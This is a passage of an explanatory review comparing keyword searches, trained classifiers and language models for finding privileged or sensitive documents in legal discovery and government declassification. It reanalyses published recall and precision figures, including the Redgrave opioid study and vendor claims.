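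Lawyers tend to overrate their own searches. *Separating the Privileged Wheat from the Chaff* (Keeling, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron in which legal teams searched 40,000 documents about a public transport accident. The teams estimated that they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. City officials had been calling the accident "the unfortunate situation", and nobody thought to search for that phrase. The experiment concerned relevance, but the same thing can happen with privilege. In a Maryland case the paper cites, a company lost its privilege over 165 documents because its search terms were inadequate and its lawyer had not sampled the documents those terms did not flag.

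### Scoring documents with a classifier

A classifier needs examples, so people begin by labelling a few thousand documents as privileged or not. The program turns each document into a list of word counts and throws away the order of the words. It then gives each word a weight, which is roughly positive if the word is typical of privileged documents and negative if it is typical of the rest. In logistic regression, the method that Gronvall and colleagues used, the score is

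score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each *x* is the frequency of one word in the document, each *w* is that word's weight, and *b* is a starting value, usually low when privileged documents are rare. The first formula converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *b* and the weights until the scores match the reviewers' labels as closely as possible.

Suppose that *b* is −3 and that "counsel" has a weight of 1.5, "advise" 1 and "newsletter" −2. An email that contains "counsel" and "advise" once each has a *z* of −0.5 and a score of 0.38. If it also contains "newsletter" once, *z* falls to −2.5 and the score to 0.08. Gronvall and colleagues did this with 20,000 words.

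Someone then has to choose a threshold above which the program flags a document. A lower threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. A keyword list has no threshold to adjust, since a document either contains a term or does not.

### Both methods on 8.7 million documents

Gronvall and colleagues compared keyword lists and trained classifiers on a confidential lawsuit in which attorneys had coded 8,715,165 documents and marked 536,788 (6.2%) as privileged. The attorneys' keyword list had more than 5,500 terms.

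The terms flagged 2,493,846 documents, including 508,549 of the privileged ones, for a recall of 94.74% and a precision of 20.39%. They missed 28,239 privileged documents and flagged almost two million that were not privileged, about a quarter of all the non-privileged documents in the collection.

Most of the terms on the list helped very little. 1,717 terms had a precision below 1%, and together they caught only 1.09% of the privileged documents. Another 359 terms, with precisions between 31% and 40%, caught 81.73% on their own. Of the documents containing "counsel" or a longer form of it, 51.89% were privileged, although lawyers generally consider it too broad a search term.

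The broad words did so well because they were largely picking up lawyers' correspondence, which a list of addresses finds more directly. When Keeling and colleagues removed all the mail to and from lawyers, the precision of "counsel" in this lawsuit fell to 28%, and that of "legal" fell from 36% to 16%. The names on an email were a better guide to privilege than most of the words in it. Across the three lawsuits they studied, the web domains of outside law firms had precisions of 81% to 93%. The general counsel, a company's most senior lawyer, was a much weaker signal, at 44% to 47%, partly because news alerts and marketing emails go to senior managers.

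The classifier did worse than the list. At 50% precision, its recall was 57.28%. At 75% precision, recall fell to 4.72%, and at 95% it was 0.25%. (The paper equates that last figure with 21,787 documents, but that is 0.25% of the whole collection; 0.25% of the privileged documents is about 1,340.) The classifier matched the list's recall only when its precision fell to about 10%, which would have required lawyers to read about five million documents, twice as many as with the list.

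But the classifier did find privileged documents that the list missed. With the threshold low enough to reach 75% recall, it flagged 89,687 documents that contained none of the listed terms, and 11,090 of those were privileged. Adding these to the documents the list found raises recall from 94.7% to 96.8%. Lawyers would have had to read about eight documents for each privileged one they gained, which seems reasonable when disclosing a single memo can damage a case. The two methods together would still have missed some 17,000 privileged documents.

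### Where the labels came from

All of these scores treat the attorneys' coding as correct, but the search terms probably influenced that coding. Gronvall and colleagues describe the usual workflow, in which counsel applies the list and then reads the hits to confirm that they are privileged. In this collection, attorneys coded every document, including the 6.2 million that contained no search term. But a reviewer who sees neither a lawyer's name nor a warning flag has little reason to suspect privilege, and first-pass reviewers miss many privileged documents even when they are looking for them.

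If the keyword list and the attorney both missed a privileged document, it was labelled "not privileged", so the miss did not lower the list's measured recall. The true recall is therefore likely to be below 94.74%. If the labels on the flagged documents are correct but attorneys recognised only half of the privileged documents that contained no term on the list, the list missed 56,478 documents rather than 28,239, and its recall was 90%. If they recognised only a quarter, its recall was 82%. The right fraction is unknown because no senior lawyer reread a random sample of the unflagged documents.

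The same labels penalise the classifier unfairly, because the researchers had to count a false alarm whenever it correctly flagged a privileged document that the attorneys had overlooked. Any company that tests a new check against its old decisions will have a similar problem, since the test favours whatever tool helped to make those decisions.

### The choice of training documents

Gronvall and colleagues trained their classifier on 14,613 documents. Early in the case, before all the files had arrived, they used a small model built for a similar lawsuit to pick out likely privileged documents. These and their attachments supplied 1,400 of the 1,711 privileged examples, and the rest came from keyword hits. The privileged examples used for training therefore largely resembled the privileged documents in the other lawsuit.

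Keeling and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the previous study, tried a simpler approach on three lawsuits, training each classifier on 5,000 random documents. Their Project C is almost certainly the lawsuit above, because it has the same numbers of documents, privileged documents and keyword hits.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 360,531 | 397,289 | 8,715,165 |
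| Prevalence of privilege | 13.0% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Share of all documents the terms flagged | 54% | 93% | 29% |
| Recall of the terms | 93.8% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Precision of the terms | 22.7% | 3.7% | 20.4% |
| Classifier's recall at 50% precision | 84.9% | 5.7% | 74.1% |
| Classifier's recall at 75% precision | 60.5% | 2.0% | 44.6% |

On Project C, the classifier trained on a third as many documents had almost ten times the recall at 75% precision (44.6% against 4.7%). The researchers used the same kind of model with the same number of words, so the choice of training documents probably explains the difference. Search terms were not consistently better than classifiers at finding privileged documents. At the keyword list's level of recall, the better-trained classifier had 17% precision, against 20% for the list. On Projects A and B, the classifier did slightly better than the list.

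Project B shows that high recall alone doesn't make a keyword list useful. Its list caught 94.7% of the privileged documents but flagged 93% of all documents, and flagging 93% at random would have caught 93% of the privileged ones. Keeling and colleagues also say that the list did about as well as reading documents at random. The classifier hardly worked either, perhaps partly because its training sample contained only 170 privileged documents, though Project C's had only 326. The terms were also far less informative in Project B, where "counsel" had a precision of 11%. A vendor could truthfully advertise "95% recall on three real matters" for these lists, but a customer with files like Project B's would still have to read nearly all of them.

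At the time, many lawyers thought classifiers could not handle privilege at all. Keeling and colleagues quote a 2013 paper by Gabriel, Paskach and Sharpe, *The Challenge and Promise of Predictive Coding for Privilege*, which found that firms used classifiers mainly to remove irrelevant documents, since none had proved fully effective for privilege. Projects A and C suggest this view was too pessimistic about classifiers as a second line of defence, but the evidence does not support using one alone.

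### Sensitive government records

Government records may not contain a lawyer's name to search for. *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues, 2014) addressed this problem for British records, which reviewers were still checking with methods designed for paper. *Enhancing Sensitivity Classification with Semantic Features using Word Embeddings* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2017) gives the fullest results. It used 3,801 government documents that trained reviewers had checked for sensitivities involving international relations and personal information. The reviewers had found 502 sensitive documents, or 13.2%.

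A classifier that used only single words caught 65.7% of the sensitive documents at 24.1% precision. The researchers' best version, which added phrases of up to seven words and word embeddings, caught 72.3% at 27.3% precision. The phrases can capture text such as the headings of a table of personal details. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, so what the classifier learns about "informant" can carry over to "assailant".

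The best version flagged about 1,330 of the 3,801 documents. Of those it flagged, 363 were sensitive, and it missed another 139 sensitive documents. The added phrases and embeddings helped it find 33 more sensitive documents than the single-word version. Its scores happen to be almost identical to those of the highest-recall system in the 2010 privilege task. In both cases, the software could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but nobody could safely release the documents it didn't flag.

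Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, studied the deliberative process privilege, which lets American agencies withhold advice and opinions that officials exchanged before a decision, but not plain facts. The documents came from the Clinton White House, mostly from the files of Elena Kagan, then a policy lawyer, and the rest from those of her colleague Cynthia Rice. A freedom of information lawyer labelled each paragraph.

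A second specialist labelled 447 of the same paragraphs. Both lawyers flagged the same 160 and disagreed on 75, so they agreed on 68% of the paragraphs that at least one of them flagged, equivalent to an F1 of 0.81. Much of the disagreement concerned "talking points" for officials about to speak in public. Courts also disagree about talking points, and two 2018 rulings from the same federal district conflicted.

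The table gives the F1 of the best trained classifier in each test, along with the scores from flagging every paragraph and from using a list of twelve keywords such as "option", "recommendation" and "candid".

| Training and test documents | Best classifier | Flagging everything | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from Kagan's files | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Both from Rice's files | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
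| Both from one batch of Kagan's files, with labels the two lawyers had agreed | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Trained on Kagan's, tested on Rice's | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Trained on Rice's, tested on Kagan's | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

On familiar files, the classifier agreed with the lawyers about as well as the lawyers agreed with each other. It lost much of its advantage on another person's files, and in the last row it barely beat flagging everything. When Baron and colleagues also removed trivial paragraphs, such as email headers and signatures, the classifiers they tested on a new person's files or a new reviewer's labels no longer beat flagging everything.

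The scores on familiar files are probably too high as well. The researchers split the collection by paragraph, so a classifier could train on one paragraph of a memo and be tested on the next. An organisation that trains a classifier on the legal department's mail and then uses it on the sales team's should expect results closer to those in the bottom two rows.

### Why sensitivity is harder to learn than topic

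Some of the words that Baron and colleagues' classifier relied on, such as "option", "idea" and "think", do suggest that someone is giving advice. But "vouchers" and "accreditation" also counted towards the privilege, while "radiation" and "prisoner" counted against it, and these were subjects that happened to be in Kagan's files. This suggests that the classifier had partly learned which topics she was still debating, which was no help with a colleague who worked on other things.

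A topic usually has its own vocabulary, so an email about oil spills will probably mention oil. But McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis wrote in a 2017 paper that sensitivity often depends on "who said what about whom". A classifier that counts words cannot represent that. It gives the same score to "The supplier told us that the minister took money" and "The minister told us that the supplier took money" because they contain the same words, though they would embarrass different people and endanger different sources.

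Phrases and embeddings recover some of this information. The British classifier caught 23 sensitive documents only after the researchers added embeddings. Nineteen of them involved international relations, and each of those 19 recounted conversations or dealings between people. But the text may not contain all the information needed to judge a document. Keeling and colleagues note that a privileged email and an unprivileged one can be almost identical except for the recipient.

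Deciding whether the law protects a document sometimes requires facts from outside it. Since 2016, American agencies have had to release even deliberative material unless they can foresee that doing so would cause harm. Baron and colleagues left this test out of their labels because a reviewer needs to know about agency policy and current events to apply it. Their classifiers' task was therefore easier than a real official's.

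"Sensitive" also covers many unrelated things. British law has 24 exemptions, and the category of personal information alone can include someone's health, finances, family life or criminal record. There may be only a handful of examples of each kind. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis describe an earlier study by Berardi and colleagues, who tested a method for choosing which of a classifier's decisions a person should check. The method helped much less with sensitivity than it had with topics, and they concluded that sensitivity was a much harder task.

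More examples are hard to get, since people rarely publish sensitive documents. The 3,801 British documents are too sensitive to share with other researchers. In *SARA*, McKechnie and McDonald (2024) instead used 1,702 Enron emails that Berkeley students had sorted into categories, and treated the personal ones, about 12%, as sensitive. One simple classifier caught 60% of the sensitive emails with 49% precision, and another caught 69% with 35% precision. McKechnie and McDonald trained both on only a fifth of the emails and meant the scores as a baseline for others to beat.

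Each collection also uses a single definition of "sensitive". *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) gives two sample Enron emails. The sensitive one mentions that an airline executive's son has diabetes. In the non-sensitive one, the sender asks whether the company might be trading with several brokers without agreements in place. This second email contains nothing personal, but few companies would want an agent to forward it to a broker. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) uses leaked American diplomatic cables with their original official secrecy markings, some of which may now be out of date.

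### Declassifying diplomatic cables

The US State Department has used a classifier on real declassification decisions. American law requires agencies to declassify historically valuable secret records after 25 years unless a review finds a reason not to. The department started with cables, a fairly favourable case because they have a uniform structure and its reviewers had already been judging them for years.

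According to Government Executive (2023), the department trained a model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on more than 78,000 cables from 1997. The model agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut the number of cables needing manual review by up to 63%. An official later said the agreement rate was 97% and attributed some of the remaining 3% to faulty data, Federal News Network reported.

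These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because only 2% of cables in the next year's batch turned out to need protection. A program that declassified everything would have been right 98% of the time. The important figure is how many of the cables that needed protection the model let through.

*Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that scored each of the 1998 cables from 0 (declassify) to 1 (exempt). It declassified cables below 0.10, marked those above 0.90 as exempt and sent the rest to people. At first, 39% of the cables fell between those thresholds. Reviewers checked a sample of the model's decisions outside that range, the team retrained it, and the share fell to 8%. Reviewers then checked a second sample.

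| Model's decision | Cables checked | Agreement expected | Agreement found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify, first check | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Exempt, first check | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% |
| Declassify, second check | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Exempt, second check | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% |

Stehle and colleagues attribute the 58.1% to reviewers who had misread the guidance. Checking a model's decisions also tests the reviewers. The mistake was not dangerous, because people reviewed every cable that the model marked for exemption.

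The main risk lies in the cables the model chose to declassify. In the second check, reviewers disagreed with about 0.5% of these decisions, or some ten cables in the sample. The department accepted the model's decisions on 80% of all cables. If the reviewers were right about those ten, the model wrongly released about 0.4% of all cables, while people held back 2%. It would then have missed roughly one in six of the cables that needed protection. This estimate rests on only about ten cables, and some of the disagreements may have been the reviewers' errors, so the true miss rate could easily be half as high or much higher. But a miss rate of one in six is compatible with the department's estimate that its process is 99% accurate.

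For records 25 years old, this may be a sensible trade-off. The US State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports that the model saved over 80% of reviewers' time and had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024. People still check samples, partly to catch changes in the cables' topics. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (2024) records that the Defense Department, which was planning its own system, also insisted on keeping people at the centre of the process.

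The State Department was more cautious with freedom-of-information requests, which can concern last month's emails. For these, it built a tool that matches new requests with earlier ones so that staff can reuse previous searches and releases. Stehle and colleagues describe automated review of the documents themselves as a highly specialised task. A company mailbox is more like those emails than like the cables, because its documents are recent and varied and the company probably has no archive of past decisions to train a model on.

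### Language models on the same records

A language model can attempt the task without such an archive, because it needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested two models on 4,502 sentences from the Clinton White House files. Other researchers had labelled 29% of these sentences as deliberative. One model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap commercial model from Google. The other was Qwen3.5 9B, chosen because it is small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card and agencies often cannot send unreviewed documents to an outside company.

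| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on labelled sentences | 72% | 62% | 0.67 |
| BERT, an older language model, trained on labelled sentences | 71% | 73% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with a one-line question | 46% | 71% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning steps and five difficult examples | 80% | 54% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a one-line question | 81% | 55% | 0.66 |

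The newer models caught more of the deliberative sentences but raised more false alarms, and BERT still had the best balance. Larooij and Graus prefer the higher recall, since failing to redact a sensitive sentence usually does more harm than redacting a harmless one. The small model's recall rose from 46% to 80% when the researchers rewrote the prompt to explain the legal test, make the model reason through each part and show it sentences of the kind it had previously got wrong. Having several copies of the model vote lowered recall to 40%.

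The comparison also favours the older methods, because BERT and the logistic regression were trained on thousands of labelled sentences, some probably from the same memos as the test sentences. The newer models were given at most five examples, all from other batches of files.

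## Language models as reviewers of legal documents

Lawyers have begun to use language models to review documents for entire lawsuits. Most published tests concern responsiveness. Fewer concern privilege, which is closer to the question an agent faces when handling email.

### Setting up the review

To find responsive documents, a lawyer writes a prompt that describes the case and explains what counts as responsive. The software sends the model each document with the prompt. The model returns a category, such as "highly responsive", "responsive" or "marginal", and a short reason with citations to the text.

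To judge privilege, the model also has to know who everyone is. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a law firm's account of one large case, describes how this works in aiR for Privilege, a product from the document-review company Relativity. A lawyer goes through the people, law firms and other outsiders named in the documents and decides whether each one's presence on a message creates privilege, breaks it or makes no difference. The user doesn't write a prompt. For the manufacturer with the late deliveries, its own lawyer and outside law firm would create privilege, and the customer would break it.

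The software combines this list with the text of the documents. According to Relativity's *aiR for Privilege*, it also uses social network graphs, which map who communicates with whom. For each document, it produces a decision, a rationale, quoted snippets and more than 20 other pieces of data that lawyers can use to check the result.

The categories are more useful than a yes or no. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* groups them by how often Relativity expects them to be right. "Wholly privileged" is in the top group. "Borderline" is for documents that the model cannot judge without outside context. Two categories in the bottom group cover common false alarms from keyword lists: messages that involve a lawyer but contain no legal advice, such as the lunch invitation to the company's lawyer, and messages full of legal language with no privileged content.

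The order of messages in an email thread also matters. If the lawyer's memo is at the bottom of a thread and a later message goes to the customer, Relativity's software should mark the whole thread "not privileged", because the customer has joined the conversation. If the customer wrote the first message but dropped out before the lawyer gave advice, the software should mark the whole thread privileged.

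These rules are sensible for a lawsuit, but an agent could make a serious mistake by following the first. If the sales team showed the memo to one customer by mistake, the company could lose its privilege, but it would still not want the agent to send the memo to every other customer. A privilege label shows whether the law lets the company withhold a document from an opponent, and the company may have many other reasons to keep it private.

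The list of people can also be wrong. If someone marks an outside lawyer as neutral, or fails to connect the lawyer's personal email address with the work one, the model may miss privileged messages throughout the collection. Relativity advises users who find one such miss to look for other documents involving the same person. Keyword searches have the same problem when nobody adds a law firm to the list, and a better model does not fix it.

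Relativity's *Privilege results fields* explains that the software labels a document "Errored" and returns no result when it has a problem with that document. A lawyer can read those documents later, but an agent that treats a missing result as permission to share would send them. The agent's software should therefore hold back any document the check failed to process.

### Repeated runs on the same document

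Unlike a keyword list, a language model may give different answers about the same document. It writes its answer a piece at a time, usually with some randomness in each choice, so two runs can put the same email in different categories. Epiq, a company that sells legal services, points out in *Why Confidence Scoring With LLMs Is Dangerous* that repeated runs can therefore rank the same documents differently and produce different recall and precision. Epiq recommends asking for a score many times and averaging the results.

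In *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks*, Huffman, Zhang and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models can effectively identify documents covered by attorney-client privilege, and that the settings controlling randomness have very little effect on performance. They also developed a method that uses the randomness, and found that it could improve accuracy significantly. Two of the researchers, Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet, had also worked on the studies of keyword lists and classifiers.

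Epiq's warning and the finding about settings are compatible. A model could find 90% of the privileged documents on both Monday and Tuesday but miss a different 10% each day. Its recall would be stable, even though it might catch a particular memo one day and miss it the other.

There are several ways to combine repeated runs, with quite different effects. Two simple rules are to flag a document if most runs flag it, or to flag it if any run does. The table shows the effect of each rule with three runs, assuming the runs are independent.

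| Document | Chance that one run flags it | Flagged by at least two of three | Flagged by at least one of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly privileged memo | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Privileged email that is hard to recognise | 40% | 35% | 78% |
| Harmless email that looks a little legal | 10% | 3% | 27% |

A majority vote reinforces the model's usual judgment, so it helps with the clear memo and the harmless email but makes the model more likely to miss the hard case. This may be why voting lowered recall to 40% when Larooij and Graus tried it on government records. Flagging a document after a single positive result catches far more of the hard cases, but also flags more than a quarter of the harmless emails in the bottom row.

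Running the model three times does little to correct mistakes it makes consistently. If nothing in the text or the list of people shows that a sender is a lawyer, the model will probably miss this in all three runs. But documents on which the runs disagree are good candidates for a person to read.

### Scores on other privilege tasks

The White House sentences that Larooij and Graus used involve a different privilege, the one for officials' deliberations, but they allow a direct comparison with older methods. BERT, the older language model, had the best F1. Larooij and Graus also report F2, which gives recall more weight than precision:

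F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall).

By this measure, the small local model with its best prompt scores about 0.73, compared with 0.71 for BERT, because it finds more of the deliberative sentences. The lead is tiny, but it suggests that a company can keep its legal mail on its own machines without giving up recall.

ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* describes another test that included privilege. The legal services company Percipient had ten versions of language models review 78 documents for responsiveness and privilege and write a log of what to withhold. Experienced attorneys graded the work. Nine of the ten versions scored within eight points of one another. The gaps grew to as much as 37 points on a separate insurance coverage analysis, which required more reasoning.

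Percipient published no separate recall or precision for privilege, so performance on the privileged documents could differ widely despite the close scores. ComplexDiscovery suspects that privilege is more like the insurance task, because a reviewer has to work out whether a message gives legal or business advice and whether an outsider's involvement has cancelled the protection. That seems plausible, but nobody has tested it.

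### Half a million documents in an antitrust case

In the Arnold & Porter account, a lawyer describes using aiR for Privilege on roughly 500,000 documents in an antitrust lawsuit. A lawyer at the firm spent close to two weeks of concentrated work sorting the people and firms, about as long as an expert would have needed to train an older classifier. For some names, the lawyer had to research the documents to find out whose side the person was on.

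The software then made a broad first pass that marked many documents as possibly privileged, and people decided which ones were. Lawyers sampled both the "privileged" and "not privileged" piles, using different signs of privilege to choose what to check. They gave more attention to the categories in between, such as mail to or from a lawyer with no apparent legal advice. The categories helped a great deal in deciding what to read first. The author made little use of the model's written reasons, although these are one of the main selling points of a language model over a classifier.

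The author puts the saving at about 75%, compared with the estimated cost of having contract lawyers read every document, which is an expensive alternative. In the 8.7-million-document lawsuit from the keyword studies, the attorneys' list flagged 29% of the documents, so reading only those would have cut the reading by 71% without a language model. A fairer comparison would be with a keyword list or a trained classifier followed by human review, which the author concedes may sometimes be cheaper. Relativity charges for each document the model reads, which adds up in a very large case, and two weeks of preparation may not be worthwhile in a very small one.

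The account gives no figures for recall or precision. Its author found that the software favoured recall over precision, as Relativity advertises, but this is one lawyer's impression from one case. The account is better evidence about work and cost than about errors. A company that wants to copy the method for its own mailboxes should budget for somebody to build the list of people and keep it current as employees, customers and law firms change.

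### A claim of 99% recall

Relativity estimates that aiR for Privilege has a recall of more than 99%, but gives no test collection, number of documents or error range to support the figure. It also says its confidence depends on users having labelled every person and firm correctly. If the software misses a privileged email because someone mislabelled a lawyer, the miss may therefore count as the user's mistake, even though the opponent still receives the email.

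To say with 95% confidence that a check's recall is above 99%, a vendor would need to test it on at least 299 randomly chosen privileged documents and find that it misses none. A check with a recall of exactly 99% has a 0.99ⁿ chance of catching all *n* documents, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If the check missed one document, the vendor would need to test about 473 in total. If 6.2% of documents are privileged, as in the 8.7-million-document case, finding 299 of them means having an expert read a random sample of about 4,800.

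The expert's labels would also have to be extremely reliable. When one company judged the same emails twice for privilege, it missed about 45% of the emails on the second reading that it had flagged on the first. A tool can score 99% against labels this inconsistent only by flagging a very wide range of documents, or by learning one reviewer's habits from documents similar to those in the test.

A tool can catch more privileged documents by flagging more documents overall. Relativity tells users to expect too many flags, but it gives no precision figure with the 99%. A buyer should ask for both figures from the same test, what share of all documents the tool flagged, and who decided which documents were privileged.

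The claim may still be true. A broad check with a carefully prepared list of people could well catch nearly all the obvious privileged mail. But the figure comes from an advertisement, which is weak evidence for a company to use in planning for one miss in a hundred.

### The Redgrave study

The evidence on responsiveness is better, and some of it is detailed enough to reanalyse. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of a language model with a team of human reviewers. *Results Are In*, a summary on Relativity's website by the study's lead author, Keeling, describes the method. The model and the human team both reviewed about 45,000 public documents from the American opioid litigation. To be responsive, a document had to contain evidence that federal requirements were complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded, so merely discussing opioids or sales was not enough.

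A lawyer spent about 18 hours on a review with aiR for Review, Relativity's tool for responsiveness, while a team of 24 people spent 1,123 hours over seven business days with active learning. In active learning, software learns from each decision the reviewers make and puts the documents most likely to be responsive first.

A subject-matter expert then judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either side's answers, and found 73 responsive. Cormack and Grossman report the results with margins of error. The counts in the table are derived from the published percentages.

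| Result on the expert's 1,000 documents | Language model | Human team with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Documents flagged | 224 | 120 |
| Responsive documents found | 64 of 73 | 47 of 73 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| False-alarm rate | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Elusion | 1.2% | 3.0% |
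| F1 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The model missed 9 responsive documents and the team missed 26, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the model also wrongly flagged 160 documents, compared with the team's 73, and the team had the higher F1 score. The model's balance of errors is probably better for a sensitivity check, provided that someone can deal with the one in six harmless documents it flags.

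Keeling argues that precision was low partly because responsive documents were rare, and the arithmetic supports this. If a quarter of the documents had been responsive, the model's precision would have been about 63% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. But precision can be high even when responsive documents are rare. Cormack and Grossman reply that reviews in the 2009 Legal Track reached precisions of 67% to 88% on topics where typically only 0.6% of the documents were responsive. Those teams put in a great deal of effort, but their results show that a false-alarm rate can be much lower than the model's.

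These results are relevant to privilege because the reviewers had to apply a legal standard and about 7% of the documents were responsive, which is close to the share that is privileged in many lawsuits. But the results apply only partly, because a reviewer can usually judge responsiveness by comparing the text with the request, while privilege depends on who the correspondents are and what has happened since. The Redgrave test did not require the model to work out whether a consultant copied on an email was helping the lawyers or merely curious.

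### The same documents on equal terms

Redgrave gave its data to Cormack and Grossman, who published a reanalysis arguing that the headline figures compare two different tasks. A document counted as found by the human review only if the software showed it to the contract lawyers and they agreed that it was responsive. Every document the model flagged counted as found by the model, and no contract lawyer could overrule it.

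The contract lawyers and the expert often disagreed about which documents were responsive. The lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the lawyers accepted. Any process in which these lawyers made the final decisions was therefore limited to about 66% recall, however good its software. Active learning came close to that limit, with 64.4%.

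Cormack and Grossman recalculated recall for both methods, first with the contract lawyers making the final decision and then without them.

| Who makes the final decision | Recall with the language model | Recall with active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Contract lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

Active learning is ahead in both rows, but the second row overstates its advantage. The 97.2% counts every document that the software showed a reviewer, which was 34,409 of the 45,004 (76%). The model flagged about 22%. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that reviewing 76% of the collection would probably cost too much to be reasonable. The software surfaced 71 of the 73 responsive documents, but the contract lawyers then wrongly rejected 24 of them.

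They made a fairer comparison with S-CAL, a method they published in 2016 that trains a classifier on a limited sample of documents. When they trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, it roughly matched the language model's combinations of recall and precision. Converting the documents to numbers took less than an hour, and training and running S-CAL then took eight seconds. Its decisions also overlapped slightly more with the expert's (0.361) than the contract lawyers' did (0.322).

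The language model did somewhat better in Cormack and Grossman's reanalysis than their conclusion suggests. Its 87.7% recall depends on a "liberal" reading of its answers, which also counts as responsive the documents it called marginal and those that produced an error. Under the "strict" reading, which counts only "responsive" and "highly responsive", its overlap with the expert was 0.421, the highest of any method they report and equivalent to an F1 of 0.59. The sample had only 73 responsive documents, so the lead over S-CAL may be due to chance. Cormack and Grossman also have an interest in the comparison, since they invented both S-CAL and the form of active learning they favour.

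Cormack and Grossman's main point still holds. Most of the 23-point gap in recall came from letting the contract lawyers overrule one method but not the other, so the study does not show that a language model is better at recognising responsive documents than a well-trained classifier. The language model does save preparation time. At the human team's pace in this study, roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, labelling 2,000 documents for S-CAL would take about 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for the lawyer working with the language model. Cormack and Grossman could not compare the total costs because Relativity would not tell them its overage charges.

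In the top row of the table, the model found 87.7% of the responsive documents by itself, but only 59.5% would have remained after the contract lawyers' review. Junior staff who hurriedly check a model's flags in a company mailbox could likewise release a third of the sensitive messages it had correctly flagged. Human checking makes a review safer only if the checkers apply the standard at least as well as the model does.

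Cormack and Grossman also list reasons not to generalise from the study. It covers one case, one human team and one set of prompts, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The 45,004 documents were not randomly selected from the full collection of 1.4 million. The press has also covered the opioid litigation extensively, and a language model may have learned from some of that coverage in training. It would have no such advantage with the manufacturer's late deliveries.

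### An expert who changed his mind

After the blind review, the Redgrave team went back to the expert with 151 documents that he had marked "not responsive" and the model had flagged. This time he could see the model's reasons and citations. He changed ten of the documents to "responsive". Keeling presents this as a sign that the model can help an expert catch his own mistakes.

Cameron concludes in *Gen AI TAR*, a critique for the trade publication Legal IT Insider, that if the ten changes were right, the expert had originally missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. The model's miss rate was almost the same when measured against the expert's judgments. The expert also moved six more documents to "borderline".

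The second look was one-sided because the expert never saw the model's reasons for rejecting documents he had accepted. Any change he made to "responsive" could therefore only improve the model's score. If the ten documents count as responsive, the model's recall rises from 87.7% to 89.2% and its precision from 28.6% to 33%. A fair second look would also have included documents the model had rejected, with and without its reasons.

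Cameron also questions whether the model corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. A fluent explanation with citations can make people check a decision less carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. The expert rejected the model's view on most of the 151 documents, which suggests he was not simply deferring to it. But without a second expert to judge the ten changes, nobody can tell how many were improvements. The same problem will arise in any company where a manager sees the check's reasoning before deciding whether the agent may send a document.

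The human team's quality control was even further off. According to Cameron, its standard check, a sample of the documents that the process had set aside, indicated that the review had caught 100% of the responsive material, but the true figure was 64%. The check could not detect documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected, which left the production set and went back to the software as examples of what not to look for. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend that a review combining several methods use a single validation sample drawn from the entire collection. Such a sample would have exposed the problem.

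### Smaller tests of responsiveness

An earlier study of the same Relativity tool found much higher precision. For *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues worked with a client and a vendor to select 1,600 documents that people had already reviewed in a real legal matter, then compared the model's decisions with the human coding. The final article reports 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. A prepublication version reported 89% and 85%, and people may still quote the higher recall.

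The final figures are equivalent to an F1 of 0.84, about twice the model's score in the Redgrave study. The tool may not have been any better at the task, because a sample with many responsive documents raises precision, and the two studies used different standards and reviewers. Results within the 1,600 documents varied by document type. The model also had mixed success at issue coding (sorting documents by the legal issue they bear on), and its accuracy often depended on the nuances of the issue. A company separating price plans from legal advice and staff complaints would probably find that the model handles some categories much better than others.

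In June 2026 the vendor DecoverAI compared nine language models on 100 documents, 27 of them responsive, using the same software around each model. ComplexDiscovery reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall, at 96.3%, but only 44.8% precision. It found 26 of the 27 responsive documents but also flagged 32 non-responsive ones. Qwen 3.6 Plus had the best F1, at 0.868. It found 23 responsive documents and flagged only three non-responsive ones.

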